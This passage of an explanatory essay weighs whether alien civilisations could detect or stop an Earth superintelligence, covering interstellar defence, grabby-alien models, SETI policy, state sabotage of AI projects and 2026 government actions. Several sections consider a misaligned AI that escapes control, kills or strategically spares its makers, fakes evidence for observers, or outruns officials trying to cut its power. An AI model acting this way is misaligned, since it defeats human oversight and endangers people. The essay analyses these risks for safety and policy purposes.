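Sending such probes need not take much effort. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* estimates that a civilisation could send one to each of those 10,000 systems by launching one a year for 10,000 years. It would have to send them before it knew which planets would produce an AI. A civilisation 100 light-years away that first noticed Earth through broadcasts from 1930 could not get a probe here before 2230, even at half the speed of light. Any watcher able to prevent a superintelligence in the next few decades has therefore probably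 been here since before radio, perhaps because it saw that Earth had life. A civilisation that wants control would gain far more from early surveillance than from long-range weapons.

### What an observer could see

Sheikh and colleagues calculated how far away today's instruments could detect today's Earth, assuming an hour of observation with the Square Kilometre Array, a large radio telescope under construction. The powerful radar that astronomers use to study planets and asteroids would be detectable from up to 12,000 light-years away, but only along its beam and while it was on. Transmissions to distant spacecraft would be detectable from up to 65 light-years away, and mobile phone networks from up to 4. People have not been sending the radar and spacecraft signals long enough for them to have travelled that far.

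An observer with larger telescopes could do better, but detecting a radar beam would not tell it that anyone was building a superintelligence. To learn that, it would need to read human communications, which is much easier from inside the solar system. Earth's radio signals may also be getting harder to detect. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) reports that a few powerful analogue transmitters dominated Earth's radio output until about 1990, and that huge numbers of weak digital devices have dominated it since.

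The intelligence explosion might happen entirely in software, on computers that already exist. Its visible effects would be indirect, such as new power stations and factories. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* describes SpaceX's plan for up to a million orbiting data centres of about 120 kilowatts each. Together they would use 120 gigawatts, less than a millionth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The company eventually hopes to add as much as 1,000 terawatts a year, or about 0.6% of that sunlight, which would be much easier to notice. But these are commercial plans made by people, and a superintelligence might build something different. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so we don't know whether it has a recognisable signature.

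When technology doubles every year, Garrett's detection window shrinks to about 20 years for observers with instruments like ours. An observer that checked each star every 50 years would catch such a window only 40% of the time. The window grows with the logarithm of the range the instruments cover, so extending that range from a factor of a million to a factor of a trillion only doubles the window to 40 years. An older civilisation should have less trouble, since it would probably recognise technologies that people have not yet invented.

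Expansion might be the easiest stage to detect, because very large structures would give off waste heat. But an AI could send probes long before it built anything so large. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry* considers a ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy equals the solar energy that falls on one square kilometre near Earth's orbit in about nine hours. An observer at another star would almost certainly miss the launch, and might learn of the AI only when a probe arrived.

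### Attack and defence between stars

Reaching the newcomer in time would not help if it could defend itself. In 2025 Stone thought that destroying things was easier than protecting them, and expected conflicts between star systems to favour the attacker in the long run, although wars have usually favoured the defender. *Colder Wars* likewise argues that mutual deterrence will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed.

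Lukas Finnveden replied to Stone that a distant attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, and that the target can dodge. Suppose a habitat 100 light-years from the attacker changes its speed by one metre per second just after the light the attacker uses to aim leaves it. When the attacker's laser beam arrives 200 years later, the habitat is about six million kilometres from its expected position, ignoring gravity. A beam 1,000 kilometres wide would have to hit about 160 million spots to cover everywhere the habitat might be. Finnveden thought this was only one argument, but it was enough for him to put the chance of offence dominance below 50%.

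The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached a similar conclusion for two equally advanced civilisations that each control a galaxy, in an analysis that Rob Wiblin presented for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Millidge considered three kinds of weapon:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning, but someone in the Andromeda galaxy would be aiming at the Milky Way with information that was five million years old by the time the beam arrived.
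- **Fast projectiles** can correct their course on the way. Defenders may see them coming, though, and need only blind them or push them slightly off course.
- **Invasion ships** have to slow down, which takes fuel and makes them very conspicuous.

Millidge concluded that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain. The defender would have to keep its population and industry scattered and moving, which would slow communication and waste some energy. He expected the defender's advantage to be much smaller between neighbouring stars, where aiming information is only years or centuries old.

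This is little help to an AI that is still on a planet. Planets follow predictable orbits, so a distant attacker can calculate where Earth will be centuries from now. A Sun-like star gives off enough energy in about a week to blow Earth apart, and sterilising its surface would take far less energy. Anders Sandberg similarly thinks that distance protects those who spread out, while everything in Earth orbit is close enough together for lasers, missiles and debris to be very dangerous.

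By 2026 Stone thought that basic physics would favour defence between stars, though he found it hard to say by how much. He suggested surrounding a star system with a massive field of debris. A gram of dust hits a projectile moving at half the speed of light with the energy of about 3,300 tonnes of TNT. Spreading one gram over every square metre of a shell as wide as Earth's orbit would take roughly a third of the mass of Ceres. The shield would not stop a laser and would be difficult to keep in place. A superintelligence might manage it given 300 years to prepare, but could not do so in ten weeks.

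High speed also makes ships with passengers vulnerable. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* argues that people living on vessels near the speed of light would have reason to fear others because their vessels are fragile. At a speed where time on board passes 10,000 times more slowly than outside, hitting a gram of dust releases about as much energy as 200 million tonnes of TNT. An attacker in such a vessel would face the same danger.

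There are two good objections to being confident that defence would work. One reader of Millidge's analysis complained that it assumes a galaxy-wide civilisation would still fight with ships, lasers and bullets, much as early designers imagined aircraft as boats in the sky. The other objection is that some dangers can't be avoided. If vacuum decay is possible and someone can trigger it, scattering habitats around a galaxy will not save them. Finnveden himself was especially worried about this case.

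Stopping an expansion that has already begun looks harder still. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) discusses the old proposal that some civilisations build probes to hunt other probes, and cites a 2019 study by Forgan which found that such hunters generally do not reduce the number of probes by much. A superintelligence therefore seems easiest to stop while it is confined to one planet, and the chance of stopping it seems to shrink quickly once it leaves. An old civilisation with machines nearby could act in time, but most others probably could not.

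### What the silent sky supports

If stopping a superintelligence is so hard, some of those built elsewhere should have escaped and spread. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, by Hanson and three colleagues, estimates how many did. The paper also calls grabby civilisations "loud", because they visibly change the regions they control. The model has three parameters:

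- **How the chance of advanced life grows with time.** If life must pass n unlikely steps, the chance that it has passed them all by time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely.
- **How often loud civilisations arise.** The model treats humanity's present date as typical of the dates on which they begin.
- **How fast they expand.** The model infers this from the fact that nobody has seen one.

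Earth's history gives a rough value for n. If Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total and life had to pass e hard steps, each step, and the time left over at the end, should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four steps. But life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests more than twelve. Hanson and his colleagues use six as a middle estimate and treat three to twelve as plausible.

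The speed estimate depends on how long an expanding civilisation stays visible before it arrives. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, if one started expanding a billion light-years away, observers would first see it a billion years later. At half the speed of light, it would reach them a billion years after that, leaving plenty of time to notice it. At 90% of the speed of light, it would arrive only 111 million years after they first saw it. If loud civilisations expand fast, anyone who could see one has probably already been overrun, so the survivors should expect to see none.

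On these assumptions, loud civilisations now hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The model also explains why humans appeared so early, even though the longest-lived stars will shine for trillions of years. Loud civilisations will eventually fill the available space, so beings like us can only arise before that happens.

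The model implies that there are few observers near Earth. It predicts even one other quiet civilisation in the Milky Way's history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations turn loud, and one active now only if fewer than about one in ten million do. Nobody would then be around to fear or welcome a new superintelligence for hundreds of millions of years. By the time it met a loud civilisation, both would probably be enormous, and the advantage of defence over attack would favour a stable border. The model therefore fits a race for territory much better than a strike on Earth.

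The 40–50% figure is an estimate that depends heavily on treating humanity's date as typical. The model also assumes that anyone born inside a loud civilisation's territory would notice, which rules out the zoo hypothesis. Kipping points out that other researchers have strongly challenged the idea of hard steps.

Kipping's own model leaves out hard steps. Its only inputs are how often galaxies produce something that spreads and makes other regions unsuitable for observers, how fast it spreads, and the earliest it can start. With a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and a speed of a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full today if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced such a thing. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

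Humanity's survival does not show that the universe is mostly empty, since observers can exist only in regions that nothing has filled. Kipping considers what follows from the self-indication assumption, which favours universes with more observers. Let λ be the rate at which spreading begins, and suppose observers arise in proportion to it. The share of space still open is e^(−kλ), where k depends on the speed and start date. The number of observers is then proportional to

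λ × e^(−kλ)

This is largest when kλ = 1, which leaves about 37% of the universe open and 63% full. The figure is fairly close to Hanson's, but the agreement is weak evidence because both depend on disputed assumptions about which observers we should expect to be.

Jay Olson's *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* suggests that accidental superintelligences could be among the largest visible phenomena in the universe. It also shows that by the time anyone saw one expanding, it would be much larger than it looked. If it spread at 90% of the speed of light, then when an observer three billion light-years away first saw the expansion begin, its edge would already have covered 2.7 billion of those light-years, measured on a scale that allows for the expansion of the universe.

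An observer in that position could not prevent the expansion and could only claim as many galaxies as possible before it arrived. If the observer saw two such expansions at that distance, 90 degrees apart in the sky, and everyone could travel faster than about 76% of the speed of light, its own expansion would eventually meet a border in every direction. Olson's calculation therefore also supports a race for territory. Nobody has seen such an expansion, which suggests that slow ones are rare but is much weaker evidence about fast ones.

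Garrett's earlier explanation was that AI ends civilisations before they can spread. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024), he estimates that a technical civilisation lasts only 100 to 200 years, because AI develops faster than the ability to settle other planets. With optimistic values for the other terms, the Drake equation becomes

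N = 0.01 × L

where N is the number of communicating civilisations in the galaxy and L is their lifetime in years. That gives only one or two at any time, so telescopes would be unlikely to find another.

An observer that accepted this account could leave newcomers alone. One 100 light-years away with weapons at half the speed of light would need 300 years to strike, and by then the civilisation would already have ended, so a rescue would also come too late. This reasoning holds only if the AI dies too, as in Garrett's scenario of a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. A superintelligence that killed its makers and survived could still spread, and Garrett describes machine civilisations as especially well suited to space.

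Garrett's later work emphasises short detection windows more than short lifespans. Telescopes are as likely to find a civilisation that dies after 100 years as one that becomes undetectable after 100 years. If advanced civilisations survive but become undetectable, any of the four responses remains possible.

The lack of contact with other civilisations may not need a special explanation. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled how often life arises, evolves, dies out and reaches a space age, and how far away people could detect it. They found that for many combinations of these values, we should expect no contact. They conclude that if Earth's evolutionary timeline is typical, the Fermi paradox is probably not a paradox.

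The silence is strong evidence only against possibilities that would probably have produced visible signs. Suppose a person starts out giving equal weight to a galaxy with no other civilisations, one with hidden police who stop every expansion, and one full of slow, visible expansionists. Suppose also that the first two would certainly look silent, while the third would have only a 1% chance of looking silent. After seeing the silence, the person should give the expansionists about 0.5% and each of the others about 49.75%. The silence almost rules out the expansionists, but it doesn't help distinguish an empty galaxy from a policed one.

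Kipping's numbers make policing a demanding explanation. Police in the Milky Way could stop local expansions, but something launched from another galaxy could still arrive. They would have to be able to defend the whole galaxy, or similar police would have to operate almost everywhere. An explanation without police requires only that such launches be extremely rare, although Kipping finds a rate that low puzzling. A working alien probe in the solar system would show that someone had been watching. Abandoned self-replicating factories around a nearby star, all halted at about the same time, would be better evidence that someone had stopped an expansion.

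## What people should expect and do

If people build a superintelligence soon, they should probably expect no visible response from space for a very long time. The news would take long to reach a civilisation without machines nearby, and nobody has found such machines. People still have to decide how fast to build AI, what goals to give it and whether to send signals to other stars, and the advice conflicts. Naudé wants people to build AI sooner, as protection. Bostrom wants an AI that is cooperative and modest. The philosopher Susan Schneider would not send signals until people know that AI is safe, while supporters of a radio warning about AI would send it now.

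### Building AI sooner

Naudé argues that moving faster on AI may be the cautious choice. Without a superintelligence of its own, humanity may eventually fall to another civilisation's. An AI could detect such a rival and defend people against it, which would give humanity at least a small chance of survival. He therefore opposes holding back AI or economic growth. He compares a civilisation that stops growing to Easter Island, which collapsed after its people could no longer build ocean-going canoes.

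The estimates he cites give little reason to hurry. One of them, from Hanson, is that humanity will meet an expansionist civilisation in about 500 million years. If that is the average wait and the risk is constant, the chance that aliens arrive in any given century is about one in five million. Building the AI a century earlier helps against them only if they arrive in that century. So building it earlier is a mistake if doing so raises the chance of losing control of it by more than one in five million, even if the AI would be certain to defeat the aliens. The threat of aliens is a reason to build a superintelligence eventually, but it leaves plenty of time to make one safe.

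If the dark forest argument is right, the danger is much closer, but a new superintelligence is what an attacker would fear most. Building the AI quickly would help if someone had already launched a weapon at Earth, perhaps after noticing its radio broadcasts, and the AI was ready before the weapon arrived.

Naudé also wants more research into the Fermi paradox, which could overturn his advice about speed. Suppose that life can start on N planets, that a share p of these produce a civilisation like ours, and that a share q of those civilisations go on to colonise their galaxies. The expected number of colonisers is

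N × p × q

Naudé puts N at more than 7 × 10^20, yet nobody has seen a coloniser, so p or q must be extremely small. If, for illustration, p were one in a million, q would have to be below about one in 700 trillion to make the expected number less than one. Finding microbes on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth would make a high p more likely. Unless colonisers are hard to see, people would then have reason to think that something stops almost every civilisation after it reaches our stage. AI would be an obvious candidate, and building it sooner would look much less cautious.

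### Transmitting and listening

Naudé advises people to keep radio silence and to avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to expand into the galaxy. Schneider, writing in Nautilus, also recommends silence for now. She calls it reckless to send strong signals to nearby stars, because even one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic. She would wait until people are confident that superintelligent AI does not threaten them. By then, their own AI could advise them on what to expect from others.

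Staying silent may not hide Earth from civilisations billions of years older than ours, if any exist. Earth's atmosphere has shown chemical signs of life for hundreds of millions of years, so a civilisation that old would already know about the planet if it had looked. Silence protects people only from observers who could pick up a deliberate message but would otherwise miss Earth. A safe AI on Earth would not show that AIs elsewhere are safe. It might reason better than people about alien minds, but it would start with the same lack of evidence.

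Even so, her advice is sensible because people can't take a message back, and they lose little by waiting to send one. For a star 100 light-years away, a 50-year pause would lengthen the wait for a reply from 200 years to 250.

The radio warning, which would tell listeners never to run code from Earth, conflicts with this advice. People would have to send it before they knew whether AI was safe, since a hostile AI might later control the transmitters. Supporters suggest aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, because no attack could arrive from there for five million years. They also think distant listeners would have longer to prepare.

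A warning gives distant civilisations more notice than nearby ones only if the AI travels by ship. A ship moving at 90% of the speed of light would reach Andromeda about 278,000 years after a warning sent when the ship left. But the warning is mainly about code that the AI might broadcast, which would travel as fast as the warning. If people transmit ten years before the AI does, every listener gets ten years' notice, however far away it is.

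Supporters also hope to influence the AI itself. The message would ask listeners to treat an AI well only if it had treated its makers well, and an AI that knew about the broadcast might expect to gain less from seizing power. However, an AI can read a published rule whether or not anyone transmits it, and if it doubts that anyone is listening, a faint signal to another galaxy would not worry it much more. The warning could also do harm if people later built a safe AI, because listeners would distrust its messages too.

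People should follow the same rule when they listen. Naudé describes how an alien superintelligence could broadcast a program that takes over any civilisation that runs it, or the plans for a machine that is really a bomb. Some supporters of the warning suggest an exception for people who expect their own AI to kill them, because an alien program might be friendlier. People who thought they had only a 10% chance of surviving their own AI would do better to run the program if it had more than a 10% chance of being friendly. But a civilisation that wants to take over others has more reason to broadcast such programs than one that doesn't, so people should not assume a typical sender is as friendly as a typical civilisation.

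### Whether an AI should think about distant minds

A misaligned AI might spare the people who built it to reassure other civilisations. Killing them would be irreversible, and keeping them alive would take few resources. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave people their planet and use all the rest. It should then spare them if it saw more than a one in two billion chance that killing them would eventually cause it to lose everything. But the sacrifice would be larger early on, when the AI had only Earth's materials, and people might also be dangerous to it because they could build a rival AI.

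Because sparing people would require so little of an AI, it would also be weak evidence that the AI is gentle. A ruthless AI could do it just as easily, so an observer who found people alive would learn very little. The observer would learn more from finding them dead, so an AI might spare people just to avoid suspicion. But that motive would only give it a reason to do what an observer could check, such as keeping a few thousand people in good health, and not even that if faking the evidence were easier. Two AIs might instead inspect each other's code, although each would risk exposing its weaknesses.

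The strength of the argument also depends on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that considers only what its actions cause would spare people if it expected somebody to find out how it had treated them and care. An AI that assumes similar AIs will reason as it does has a further reason to spare people if it would prefer a universe of restrained AIs. An AI that treats its own choices as evidence could decide to spare people or to kill them, because it might take killing its makers as a sign that it is ruthless enough to survive.

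All of this requires the AI to think carefully about distant superintelligences, which some AI safety researchers believe an early AI should not do. To predict a hostile mind in detail, the AI might have to simulate it, and the simulated mind might find a way to influence the computer it runs on. The AI might also conclude that a distant superintelligence would do something terrible unless the AI obeyed, and so give in to a threat nobody had made. It might even come to believe it was in a simulation run by that superintelligence. No early task seems to need such reasoning, so designers could try to build an AI that avoids it.

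Other researchers find these dangers far-fetched. Banning AIs from thinking about aliens might also remove a misaligned AI's reason to spare people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned and that thinking about aliens would lead a misaligned one to spare people 10% of the time. Allowing such thoughts would save people in 2% of cases. But it would do more harm than good if the thoughts corrupted an otherwise safe AI more than 2.5% of the time. The benefit is probably smaller than this calculation suggests, because an AI that had escaped human control would not be bound by the ban. The ban would mostly restrict AIs that were still under control, which are the ones people would want to protect from manipulation.

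A ban conflicts with part of Bostrom's advice, because an AI cannot follow cosmic norms without considering who might hold them. People could still give an AI modest, easily satisfied goals, which would also make it easier for humans to live with. They could do this first and leave the search for distant norms until they had good reason to trust the AI's judgement. A modest AI might lose the race for territory that Naudé describes, but by his figures there would be time to reconsider.

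### Sabotage between rival states

Rival states are the only comparable actors we can observe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

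*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that if one state tried to build the only superintelligence, other states would want to stop it before it succeeded. A state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons so quickly that it could defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the AI peacefully, and even its allies would be in danger if it lost control. Other states could sabotage the project because the most advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to put underground, laboratories with weak security and fragile chip supply chains. A state that foresaw the sabotage would have less reason to start.

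Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human help, a process that could produce an intelligence explosion. Rivals could respond in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage and ending, at the extreme, with attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues deny calling for attacks. They want states to agree in advance on what would provoke each step, allow inspections and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic.

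This fear closely resembles the dark forest argument, in which a weak rival may suddenly become too strong to stop. But the saboteur targets a project, and the people who run it can survive, negotiate and rebuild. The saboteur can also succeed by only threatening to attack, which a hunter in the dark forest has no time to do.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a rival can always take one more small step without clearly crossing a line. States might not detect a hidden project or recognise how dangerous it was. An attack might also fail, because the owner could rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Carrying out a threat of sabotage could also be too dangerous, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently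 damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

Whether sabotaging a rival's project is worthwhile depends heavily on how likely the sabotage is to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project has a 20% chance of ending a state's independence, and that sabotage has a 5% chance of starting a war that would be just as bad. Sabotage that works half the time lowers the risk to independence by 10 percentage points, which justifies the added risk of war. If it works only a fifth of the time, it lowers that risk by 4 points, which is less than the risk it adds.

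Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Saboteurs would act before the danger arrived, so they would only need to believe that a project was about to threaten them, not survive a first strike or identify an attacker. Red lines can also be somewhat vague and still deter, since nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and rivals appear unwilling to test the limit.

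Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise an objection that is harder to answer. As Hendrycks and Khoja summarise it, a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

A state making the threat therefore has to leave its rival something worth keeping. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to the rival, an ordinary AI programme is worth 30, and successful sabotage would leave it with nothing. The rival does better to keep the ordinary programme than to race for dominance if sabotage would succeed more than 70% of the time. If it had to give up AI completely, it would do better to race unless sabotage was certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest something close to this when they propose tying the threat to especially risky methods,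 such as a recursion. They add that having to spend resources on protecting itself would slow even a determined racer.

Sabotage also has to come in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are of months or years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to set the threshold for an attack at some earlier, more ordinary activity, which would make the attack harder to justify.

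By 2026, some analysts were proposing alternatives to both racing and sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against whatever a rival's AI might produce. This strategy rejects the idea that the first state to build advanced AI will necessarily win for good. It also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals.

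### What is different on Earth

Rival states differ from distant civilisations in ways that make both agreement and sabotage easier.

| | Rival states | Civilisations 100 light-years apart |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a message to arrive | Less than a second | 100 years |
| Communication | Translators, embassies and spies | Perhaps no common language |
| Biology | The same needs and weaknesses | Perhaps nothing in common |
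| Repeated dealings | Daily | One exchange every 200 years |
| A rival's technology | They can buy, copy or steal it | They could copy only what a signal or probe brought them |

Short delays let a state watch a project until late in its development and choose a limited response, but they also give leaders less time to discover a mistake. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, recounts a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. The chain of suspicion can therefore begin with false information from a machine that one side trusts, even between governments that can talk to each other without light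 delay.

Because all humans share the same biology, an AI that escaped control and killed people would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, giving their states a common enemy. A machine civilisation, by contrast, might survive conditions that would kill every human. But sharing a weakness does not make human states trust each other, and each may think its own AI is the safe one.

Repeated dealings make cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose two states repeatedly face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both betray and 5 for a lone betrayer. Each cooperates until the other betrays it, then betrays in every later round. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and betraying now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is better when δ is above one half. States that expect to deal with each other for decades easily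 meet that condition for most disputes.

A superintelligence could change this by making one betrayal decisive. If the winner never has to deal with the loser as an equal again, δ falls towards zero and the usual reason for restraint disappears. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an AI treaty, with a penalty larger than the violator's gain. The penalty must exceed the gain because violators may escape detection. If they have a 50% chance of getting caught, it must be more than twice the gain.

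It is unclear who could punish a state that already had a superintelligence. Manheim suggests that the agreement could include instructions for the future AI on how to remedy the betrayal that created it. Like the radio warning, these instructions would address a machine that does not exist yet. They would not need alien listeners, but they would work only if the AI cared about what people had agreed.

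The chance to copy a rival's technology may be the most important difference. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and that it could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A state that can catch up this way has less reason to start a war. One reply to their article argues that even a gap of a few months could become decisive if AI research suddenly accelerated, and that stealing a model is a mild form of sabotage because it removes the leader's advantage. A distant civilisation could catch up this way only by running code written by strangers.

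### What governments did in 2026

The American government's main intervention in 2026 was against an American AI company, Anthropic. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) links the dispute to worries about the models' hacking abilities. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models everywhere because it could not check the nationality of all its users. According to Lawfare, the ban was the first time the United States had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Until then, it had applied them to AI almost entirely by restricting computer chips.

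The government relaxed the order within weeks. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July, and Anthropic began working with the government to offer Mythos to more organisations, including some abroad.

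Other governments mostly tried to get access. The European Union negotiated for weeks to use Mythos, then lost access days after Anthropic offered it. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed a scheme to share advanced AI with trusted partners. A civilisation that discovered a foreign superintelligence would have no quick way to get access to it, so it would lack one of the easiest peaceful responses.

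Washington then built a broader system of control. An executive order had called for companies to voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the government's request. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed its framework in August but declined to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

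In 2020, China added AI technologies such as recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Both countries have tried to keep some of their own technology from others, which is closer to containment than to attack.

Iran attacked data centres in 2026, but for reasons other than stopping an AI project. On 1 March, its drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that these were among many strikes on Gulf states after American and Israeli attacks killed Iran's supreme leader. Kahn (2026) describes outages in services such as banking and payments. The strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to hit, but they don't show that a state would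 start a war to stop an AI project, because the war had already begun.

None of these events looks like open sabotage of a rival's AI project. This is only weak evidence against MAIM, the theory of mutual sabotage, because any sabotage might have been kept secret and none of the models involved was a superintelligence. States may be content to restrict and buy AI while they think they can catch up, but they may behave differently if one of them seems about to leave the others behind. They could make mistakes less likely by agreeing on emergency communication channels and on what each would treat as a bid for dominance. Both steps would be useful even if the theory is wrong.

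States also need to be able to stop an AI at home. Biddle mentions an American bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt AI development. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if American officials tried to cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped control. It finds that neither federal nor state authorities could do so both quickly and legally. Officials might not know which building the AI was running in, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres working after they lost their connection to the grid. Current proposals concentrate on who should give the order, but officials also need a way to find the machines and shut off their backup power.
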